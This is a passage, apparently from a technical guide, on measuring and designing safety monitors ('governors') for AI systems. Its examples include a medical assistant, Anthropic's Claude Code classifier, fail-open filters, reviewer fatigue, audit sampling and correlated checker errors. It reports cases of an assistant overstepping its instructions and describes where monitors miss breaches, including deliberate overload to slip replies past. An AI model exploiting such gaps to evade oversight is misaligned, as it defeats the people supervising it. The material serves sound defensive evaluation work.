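| Both stages, unrelated errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both stages, 30% of false alarms repeated | 90 | 300 | 23% |

The second stage will probably repeat some of the first stage's errors, because it reads only replies that were hard for a similar model to classify. For example, both stages might flag a correct but unusually large dose for a heavy teenager. This kind of second stage also can't catch the five breaches that the first stage passed. It can only release more, which raises the miss rate from 5% to about 10% in this example.

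Anthropic's governor for Claude Code shows both effects. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped its instructions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
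|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At the medical assistant's base rate, these figures would raise precision from about 1% to 17%. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the governor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) has not agreed to have its history overwritten. A third reading of the same conversation would probably repeat this mistake.

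The second stage can also be a person. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decides only when it is confident and refers everything else to a person or a stronger model. The version trained for better calibration handled about three-quarters of the cases itself, compared with about two-fifths for the version without that training. The less calibrated version scored high on accuracy for the cases it kept, but mainly because they were easy.

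### Correcting an action by degrees

Blocking is a crude response when the proposed action is a quantity, such as a speed or a flow rate, because a slightly smaller quantity may be acceptable. Mechanical Conscience, the framework that Batzorig and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the proposed action $u_{\text{base}}$ with

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \left[\lVert u - u_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u)\right]$$

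The first term penalises changes to the action. The second is the weighted sum of norm violations, $\Psi$, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that sets how strongly the governor corrects.

Suppose a hospital pump's controller proposes a flow of 12 ml an hour and the limit is 10. With one norm of weight 1, the violation is $u - 10$ for any flow above the limit. If $\eta = 2$, the best flow is 11:

$$(11-12)^2 + 2(11-10) = 3$$

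Both 10 and 12 ml give a total of 4, so the governor has halved the violation but left the pump above its limit. Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as just large enough to restore acceptability, but in this example that is true only if $\eta$ is at least 4. For a hard limit, the operator should require $\Psi = 0$ instead of trading violations against the size of the change.

The framework also adds up the violations over time, in a total it calls mechanical guilt:

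$$G_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,\Psi_t$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a violation at the start counts in full but the same violation 20 steps later counts only 12%. A monitor looking for a system that is getting worse would want the opposite weighting. The total also has no effect on the correction formula, which uses only the current violation. Arkin's guilt score did change what the robot could do, by taking away its weapons.

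Batzorig and colleagues simulated four agents crossing a shared space to reach their own goals. Without correction, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Correcting each agent only for its own norms reduced this to 17.9%, and adding norms for pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%. The full version, which also penalised deadlocks, reduced it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The simulation supports including norms for interactions, but Batzorig and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and did not compare their method with competing ones.

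Applying this to text would require a sensible way to measure how different two replies are. Counting changed characters can be misleading, since changing "5 ml" to "15 ml" adds one character but triples the dose.

### A governance gate for card transactions

Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, tried to measure whether a governor's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The governor supervised a fraud classifier on a dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The study trained the classifier on the earliest 227,845 transactions and tested it on the rest, because in real use later transactions may differ from earlier ones.

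The governor gave each classification a score, based mainly on how unusual the transaction looked and how confident the classifier was. It released classifications that scored at least 0.72, blocked those at 0.68 or below, and attached an explanation and a flag to those in between. Al Shehri added artificially distorted transactions to the stream, chose the settings on one half and reported results on the other. Splitting the data this way is good practice because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it. However, the reported decisions add up to 57,062, which is the entire test period of 56,962 transactions plus 100 distorted ones, so it is unclear whether the two halves were separate.

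The measure of success was the cost of the errors the gate stopped divided by the cost of running it, including delay, false blocks and the added explanations. A ratio above 1 means the gate saves more than it costs.

| What counts as a harmful error | Value returned per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| Any unreliable output, even if it happens to be right | 4.52 |
| Only wrong classifications | 0.51 |
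| Only wrong classifications, weighted by cost | 0.69 |

The favourable result depends heavily on the distorted transactions. The errors the gate stopped under the first definition, 104 in total, consisted of 99 of the 100 distorted transactions and five of the classifier's 27 mistakes on ordinary transactions. When the distortion doubled values instead of multiplying them by eight, the gate caught 2 in 100 distorted transactions.

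The ratio can also rise when a gate catches fewer errors. In a separate comparison, switching off the check for unusual transactions raised the ratio from 57.6 to 480, while the share of distorted transactions caught fell from 99% to 1%. The weakened gate stopped few errors, but the ratio rose because the gate cost almost nothing to run. Al Shehri concludes that nobody should report the ratio without the share of errors caught. A simpler remedy is to subtract the running cost from the value of the stopped errors, which gives a gate that stops almost nothing a value near zero.

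### Delay and outages

On an idle server, the card gate took 3.74 milliseconds on average, which no customer would notice. With 64 requests at once on a small two-core machine, half of them took more than 103 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 838. A governor that runs a language model is much slower even on an idle server. The medical assistant would be busiest during an epidemic, so its operator should test the governor at the traffic expected then.

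An overloaded governor may not respond at all, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the system will then release outputs unchecked ("fail open") or release nothing ("fail closed"). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its filter fails open: if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error message. A developer whose software doesn't check for that message won't know that the text is unfiltered.

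Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it. The exception is reports from helper programs, which the main assistant still receives with a note to verify the work. This exception is reasonable because a report can be checked later, while a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

Al Shehri tested a governor that was unavailable for 1% of requests. Failing open released 575 outputs unchecked and reduced the value returned only from 4.52 to 4.48, whereas failing closed denied 574 correct outputs and reduced it to 1.29. At a failure rate of 5%, failing closed reduced the value to 0.34.

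The cost rule gives a similar answer for the medical assistant. If the governor fails for 1,000 replies, about one will be a breach. Under the invented costs, releasing them all costs about 1,000 units, compared with about 50,000 for blocking them all. The answer changes for types of reply where breaches are much more common. It changes completely if somebody overloads the governor on purpose, because the replies they want to get through are not a random sample. The service could fail open for questions about opening hours and fail closed for children's doses and bookings.

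### Reviewers who stop paying attention

Referring doubtful replies to a person works only if that person reads them carefully. If each nurse reviewed 100 flags a day, the medical assistant's 1,094 flags would occupy 11 nurses, and each would find about nine breaches and 91 acceptable replies. People who review mostly false alarms tend to start approving replies automatically, which is known as alarm fatigue.

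Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an assistant's commands while working on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's governor blocked the same command in 89% of cases. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

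Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs. The decline over a session may also have causes other than the number of prompts, such as general tiredness, or fast and careless testers reaching 50 prompts more often. The 97% approval rate among real users does not by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But even the testers' early performance was poor, and the setting probably does not explain all of that.

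A nurse trained to check doses would presumably do better than these testers, but moderate inattention is enough to change the best response. The earlier table assumed that nurses catch every breach referred to them. If they catch half, a referral costs $20 + 500p$ and a warning costs $1 + 500p$, so the warning is cheaper at every level of risk. The service would be paying 11 nurses to prevent no more harm than the warning does.

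The service can find out by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally adding a known breach to the nurses' queue, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a patient. If the nurses catch fewer of these as the day goes on, shorter shifts may help. If they catch few even in the morning, the service needs to send them fewer false alarms, either by adding a second stage or by raising the threshold and accepting more missed breaches.

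## Measuring the governor's error rates

The 5% miss rate and 1% false positive rate given for the medical assistant's governor were assumptions. A real health service would have to measure both by comparing the governor's verdicts with the correct ones. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts, so the service would have to ask people which replies are breaches, and people disagree.

### How much people agree

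Suppose two nurses read the same 200 replies, which the service chose because many are doubtful. Each nurse marks 20 as breaches, but only 12 of these are the same. They disagree about 16 replies and agree about the other 184, or 92%. That sounds high, but two nurses who each marked 20 replies at random would agree about 82% of them, because both would pass most replies:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

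Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the part that chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) uses a standard scale on which 0.56 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The counts are more informative than the word "moderate". Of the 28 replies marked by at least one nurse, only 12 were marked by both.

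Annotator agreement in recent safety datasets depends heavily on the task. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) gave annotators a fairly easy one, deciding whether a model had complied with a plainly harmful request. *SalamahBench* (2026) had them answer several questions about Arabic prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) asked people to judge prompts and replies together, and *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) asked them to choose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) probably has the hardest set, because it deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified.

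| Dataset | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 182 of 183 labels, kappa 0.963 |
| *SalamahBench* | 91.0% to 94.4%, kappa 0.820 to 0.888 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 92.6%, kappa 0.664 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | 85.5% of 27,819 labels |
| *Paved with True Intents* | kappa 0.55 |

A governor has to check replies, and error rates measured on prompts probably understate how often it gets those wrong. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set covering South-East Asian languages and cultures, agreed less about replies than about prompts, and least about cases in the "sensitive" category.

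The third row of the table shows how such disagreement affects an error rate. One annotator marked 161 prompt-and-reply pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. The published agreement figures imply that they labelled about 1,050 pairs and both marked about 93 as harmful. If the first annotator's labels were the answer key, the second would have a miss rate of 42%. If the second's were the key, the first would have a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 7%. A governor that copied one annotator perfectly would have the same error rates as that annotator when scored against the other.

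In the same study, a language-model judge's labels matched the first annotator's more often (95.4%) than the second annotator's did. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. It marked 163 pairs, almost the same number as the first annotator, so the two may use a similar threshold. A governor whose measured accuracy is higher than the agreement between two people may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the reference labels. This is less of a concern if the labels combine several people's judgments, because their individual quirks partly cancel.

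### Slips and real disagreements

Human labellers sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. For *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers discussed the definitions and some examples, then labelled 1,000 model replies and reached kappas of 0.91 to 0.95. Many of the remaining disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a brief warning inside a long reply. Others came from an unclear boundary between harmless replies and refusals, which more careful reading would not have settled.

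The health service can separate the two kinds of disagreement by returning each disputed reply to both nurses with the other's reason. One nurse might say, "I missed the line about her weight," and change the label. But suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks how long people with the disease usually live, and the assistant answers truthfully. One nurse approves of the honesty, and the other thinks the reply breaks a rule against causing needless distress. Neither has misread the reply, so they will probably still disagree after seeing each other's reasons.

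When breaches are rare, even a low rate of labeling mistakes can make a governor look much worse than it is. Suppose a nurse labels 100,000 random replies, correctly marks all 100 real breaches, and wrongly marks one in 500 of the acceptable replies as breaches. The answer key then contains about 200 false breaches along with the 100 real ones, so a perfect governor would appear to miss two-thirds of all breaches. A second nurse could remove most of the false ones by checking only the 300 marked replies.

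Collecting more labels doesn't resolve a real disagreement. If three nurses split two to one on a reply, a majority vote gives it the same label as a reply on which all three agreed. The service could rewrite the rule about distress to cover the cancer question. Or it could report the governor's miss rate separately for disputed and undisputed breaches, because passing a reply that every nurse would have stopped is a worse failure than passing one that divided them. Replacing the nurses with language models would not remove the disagreement either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the labels in a well-known safety dataset.

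Disputed labels can still be useful. When *Paved with True Intents* replaced the original labels on its borderline prompts with new human ones, the F1 score of its guard models rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it suggests that the new labels contained more than noise.

### Misses that nobody sees

Even with perfect labels, the service would learn little about misses from the replies its governor flags. On an average day, staff who read all 1,094 flagged replies would find 95 breaches. They should expect that result if there were 100 breaches and the governor missed 5%, but they would find practically the same if there were 190 breaches and it missed half. The two cases differ only in how many breaches are among the replies the governor passed.

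Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case from their own company, which makes an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts found 23 distinct defects. A review of only the reported failures would have missed all of them.

The cause was mostly the way the system handled the judge's notes. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The gate ignored the scores anyway and reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed test. The study is therefore better evidence of how a warning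 can get lost than of how well language models spot defects.

### How many labels it takes

The medical assistant's governor passes 98,906 replies on an average day, and five of them are breaches, about 1 in 19,800. An auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen passed replies a day will find a breach about once every 20 days.

Finding no misses is weak evidence unless the sample contains many breaches. If the miss rate is $m$, the probability that the governor catches all of $n$ breaches is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make such a perfect score only 5% likely:

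$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a governor that catches all of 300 breaches has a miss rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to the catch rate instead. Their gate caught none of 23 defects, so it probably catches at most $3/23$, or 13%, of such defects.

At one breach per 1,000 replies, the service would have to label about 300,000 random replies to find 300 breaches. A nurse who reads 100 a day would need 3,000 working days. Even then, if the governor's true miss rate were 5%, it would miss about 15 of the 300, and the service could conclude only that the rate is somewhere between 3% and 8%.

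Staff who already read the flagged replies know how many breaches the governor catches, so they can save most of this work by sampling only the passed replies. Suppose they read 30,000 random passed replies and find no breach. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 10,000 passed replies is a breach, or ten a day. With 95 breaches caught a day, ten misses would mean a miss rate of just under 10%. This method needs a tenth as many labels, but staff would find no breach only about 22% of the time, because 30,000 passed replies would contain one or two breaches on average.

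### Looking where breaches are more likely

An auditor can find misses faster by reading more of the replies that the governor almost flagged. Suppose four of the five daily misses are among the 1,000 passed replies with the highest scores. An auditor who reads 500 of those and 500 of the others each day will find about two of the five misses.

These two are no longer typical of all passed replies, so the auditor has to weight them. A breach found among the high scorers counts twice, because the auditor read half of them, while one found among the other 97,906 counts 196 times. Over 20 days, the auditor would find about 40 breaches among the high scorers and estimate four misses a day. There is roughly a 10% chance of also finding a breach among the rest, which would raise the estimate to nearly 14 a day. The estimates average five a day, the true figure, but any one of them can be far from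 it.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see posts that violate its policies. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, the company draws each post with a probability proportional to

$$C\,(s + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views, $s$ is a model's risk score and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps even the safest-looking posts in the draw. For the medical assistant, $C$ would be 1 because each reply has one reader. The constant is easy to leave out and important to keep. Without it, the audit would almost never include the breaches that the governor was most confident were harmless. Complaints are not a good substitute for sampling, since the prevalence that Pinterest measured correlated only weakly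 with confirmed reports from users.

All of this depends on auditors recognising a breach when they read one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed more target items when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one experiment, individual miss rates were above 50% when 10% of the items were targets, and pooling more people's judgements did not lower the miss rate. This is because a majority vote can miss even more breaches when each person misses more than half. For example, if three people each independently miss 60% of breaches, their majority vote misses about 65%.

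Auditors of the medical assistant's passed replies may do even worse, because one breach in 19,800 is far rarer than one in ten. The number of misses they find is best treated as a minimum.

### Planted and synthetic breaches

Instead of searching for real breaches, the service could write 300 bad replies, mix them with real ones and count how many the governor passes, with a safeguard to keep the bad replies from reaching patients. It could then apply the rule of three after one afternoon, without labelling 300,000 replies. Ravindran could likewise count the Moral Anchor System's errors because the experiments used deliberately added drift.

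But planted breaches include only the kinds that someone has thought of. Staff who wrote the rule about children's weight will plant doses given without a weight, and the governor's designers will have prepared for those. Staff are unlikely to plant a case where the AI recommends paracetamol in one message and a cold remedy that also contains it ten messages later, until this has happened to a patient. The measured miss rate therefore applies only to the kinds of breach that were planted, and the rate for other kinds is probably higher.

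Planting breaches in the auditors' queue measures how many breaches the auditors miss, and the service could use that rate to adjust the audit's results. But if one reply in 100 is a planted breach, breaches are about 200 times as common in the queue as among passed replies. The auditors will probably be more alert than usual, which would introduce a different bias.

Language models can write thousands of synthetic breaches, with more variety than a few nurses could manage. However, the set may contain only what the generating and selecting models classify as breaches. Parziale and colleagues built their test set this way, keeping only prompts for which one judge had found a violation. A safer method is to take real replies and change one fact, such as "5 ml" to "15 ml". The label is then certain and the style is authentic, although the test covers only errors of that type.

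### Tests from outside the developer's own benchmark

A service that buys a guard model may still need to do its own labelling, because the developer's published error rates usually come from data that resemble the training set. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) measured how a mismatch between training and test data affects a small guard model that checks prompts. On one public test set, the best version trained on matching data had an F1 score of 87.5%, compared with 82.1% for the best version trained on a different dataset.

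Young found a much larger drop among ten guard models from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba. The model with the best overall accuracy got 91.0% of prompts from public collections right but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the first figure. The comparison is rough, though, because only 145 prompts were new. Of these, 135 were harmful and many were written to be deceptive, so the second figure mostly reflects misses on hard cases. The paper also gives the total number of prompts as 1,445, but its counts for the individual sources add up to 1,545.

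A health service should expect a result between these two. Neither study tested replies about medicines, so the only way to measure the governor's error rate on them is to run it on a few hundred of the service's own labelled examples.

### Correcting the count for the governor's errors

Suppose the service has measured both error rates and now wants to know how often its assistant commits a breach. The share of replies that the governor flags is a poor answer because it mixes real breaches with false alarms:

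$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

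For the medical assistant this is $(0.01094 - 0.01)/0.94$, or 0.1%, which is correct. The uncorrected flagged rate is almost 11 times as high.

The numerator is a problem because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The table shows what happens if the service assumes a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1% but one of them is wrong. The true breach rate is 0.1% throughout.

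| What is really the case | Flagged rate | Estimated breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions are right | 1.094% | 0.100% |
| The false positive rate is 1.05% | 1.144% | 0.153% |
| The false positive rate is 0.9% | 0.994% | −0.006% |
| The miss rate is 10% | 1.089% | 0.095% |

Underestimating the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points makes the estimate 53% too high, and overestimating it by 0.1 points makes the estimate negative. Doubling the miss rate hardly changes the estimate. Dobi and colleagues also find that false positives matter more than misses at Pinterest, and they choose their labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives low. They apply the correction only when the false positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labelling model's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. For the medical assistant, the false positive rate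 is nine-tenths of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary but unreliable.

To know the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the service would have to label about 150,000 acceptable replies. If it instead labelled 150,000 random replies and counted the breaches, it would find about 150 and know the breach rate to within about 16%, so the correction isn't worth the labelling here. Reading the flagged replies takes even less work. If staff find 95 breaches among a day's flags, they can divide by 0.95, the share of breaches the governor catches, and estimate that day's total at 100 without using the false positive rate.

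The formula also fails when a governor flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can then recover the number of defects, however well the governor's miss rate has been measured.

### What it costs to estimate the judge's errors

The correction is more useful when failures are common, as they often are in tests of difficult questions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify that a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small set of outputs to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge then labels a much larger set.

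Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of good outputs. A system exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

$$0.10 + (0.90 - 0.10) \times 0.25 = 0.30$$

If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly and had its verdicts on 10,000 outputs, the tester could certify any system with a flagged rate below about 29%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 24%. If the error rates come from only 100 human labels, the method of Feng and colleagues requires a flagged rate below about 25%, or a true failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the tester would need a failure rate below about 18%. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore add very little unless the tester gets more human labels.

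Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when using the judge gives better results than using the human labels alone. For a judge as accurate as the medical assistant's governor, and a limit close to the true failure rate, this condition implies that the judge helps only if failures make up more than about 1.2% of outputs. In most of their experiments, a rival technique called prediction-powered inference outperformed theirs. It starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce the noise. Feng and colleagues caution that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and that safety judgements are harder to handle because the human labels are themselves in dispute. Lee and colleagues assume that people have settled their disagreements beforehand.

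Researchers can allocate human labels better by considering which error rate matters most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of about ten acceptable replies and ten breaches, then labeling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For the medical assistant, their formula would give several hundred acceptable replies for every breach, because an error in the false positive rate matters much more.

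Published papers differ in how much they rely on the correction. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, reports corrected figures and widens its margins of error to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their instructions, and its judge flags too many violations. The paper reports corrected figures only as a sensitivity check, alongside a minimum based on violations that a program could verify. This approach seems better when the judge's error rates come from a small pilot.

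### Reusing a correction

Calibration takes a lot of work, so an operator may want to do it once and reuse the result for the next version of the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The correction divides by $1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false positive rate}$, which measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones. When this value is small, the division magnifies every other error.

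When one judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the judge was far less reliable on the second. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying one model's calibration to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* relies on a judge's error rates staying the same before and after a change, and Fiedler's result is a reason to check that they do. Labeling a few dozen outputs from the new version would reveal a difference this large, but not a small one.

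### Margins of error that are too narrow

Even a careful estimate usually comes with a margin of error that covers only the choice of test items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured other sources of error by having three judge models rate 141 replies from a safety benchmark several times, with differently worded prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and another 16.7% arose because judges disagreed about particular replies. The wording of the prompt by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

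In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so correct margins of error would be two to three times as wide. More data can make the problem worse by narrowing the confidence interval around a single judge's estimate. In a test on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

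Using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error on the safety benchmark, at nine times the cost. Running every combination many times would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for this work, though the findings are unfavorable to the benchmark. The exact figures come from 36 prompts and three judges and would differ elsewhere, so a health service would need to run a small pilot with its own replies.

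Averaging also removes only the errors on which the judges differ. If all three fail to recognise "one small spoonful" as a dose, they will agree, and their average will be wrong despite its narrow margin of error.

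## Shared errors, independence and formal proof

Operators add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. If each checker misses 5% of breaches and either one can block a reply, the pair will miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, only if one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's. Engineers who build safety-critical software have studied this assumption of independence since the 1980s, and it is usually false.

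### Hard cases

These engineers often run a second program, written separately for the same job, alongside the original. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a theory of cases where such programs fail on the same input. Its key idea is that some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

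The same reasoning applies to governors. Let $\theta_A$ be the probability that checker A misses a particular breach, which varies from breach to breach, and let $p_A$ be its average, A's overall miss rate. With the same notation for checker B, a formula from Littlewood and Miller gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when breaches that are hard for one checker also tend to be hard for the other.

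Suppose both checkers catch every breach in the easier nine-tenths of cases and miss half of those in the hardest tenth, and that their misses within that tenth are unrelated. Each checker then misses 5% of all breaches. Both miss a quarter of the breaches in the hardest tenth, or 2.5% of all breaches, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent overall. Of the medical assistant's 100 daily breaches, one checker would miss five, and both would miss two or three. The excess arises only because the same cases are hard for both checkers, which can happen even if they have different suppliers and share no training data.

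The covariance can also be negative. If one checker missed only breaches involving slang, the other missed only breaches involving arithmetic, and no breach involved both, they would never miss the same breach, although each still missed 5%. An operator choosing a second checker should therefore consider which breaches it misses as well as how many.

A small test can reveal the problem. If staff plant 300 breaches, fewer than one on average will get past both checkers when their errors are independent, compared with seven or eight at the rate in the example. The result applies only to the kinds of breach that staff thought to plant.

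If either checker can block a reply, their false alarms also add up, unlike in the two-stage screening described earlier, where the second stage can only release replies. Two checkers that each flag 1% of acceptable replies could together flag up to 2%, or about 2,000 a day. The total is lower when the checkers are similar, because their false alarms overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

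Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it.

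Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, again about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed in only 97 of the million cases, and one Virginia program also failed in 94 of those.

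Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. In a questionnaire, the students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

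By the published counts, a second program was still worth having. The average program failed on 702 of the million cases, and the average pair failed together on 13, about 54 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together once in nearly three million cases.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application and that other programs might behave differently. The programmers were students, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program that shared several faults with the others. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The two sides are easier to reconcile than their dispute suggests, because separate development could bring a large benefit that is still well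 below what multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would predict. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus flight controls built from separately developed software have a long record with apparently no critical failure, which is compatible with such a benefit.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors, and using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

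After controlling for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one, where the analysis also controlled for features such as architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models had no publicly stated connection.

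Every model in a large group can share these errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 problems with up to ten options and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Some of the unanimous "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

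Agreement on a wrong option is not the same as a joint miss. A governor's verdict is yes or no, so two governors that are both wrong about a reply always agree. The important question is how often they are wrong about the same reply. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a formula built like Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

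For yes-or-no verdicts, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy. The two checkers in the earlier example are both right on 92.5% of breaches and both wrong on 2.5%, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 95%. With $c_{\text{exp}}$ at 90.5%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.47. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

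Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In a preliminary analysis, question difficulty explained little of this trend, so more capable models may share misconceptions rather than just fail on the same hard questions.

Similarity between models also affects how they judge each other. Earlier studies by Panickssery and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues found that language models favour their own writing, so several public rankings exclude the judge model. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by having nine judge models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the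 Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against the small Qwen's 41%.

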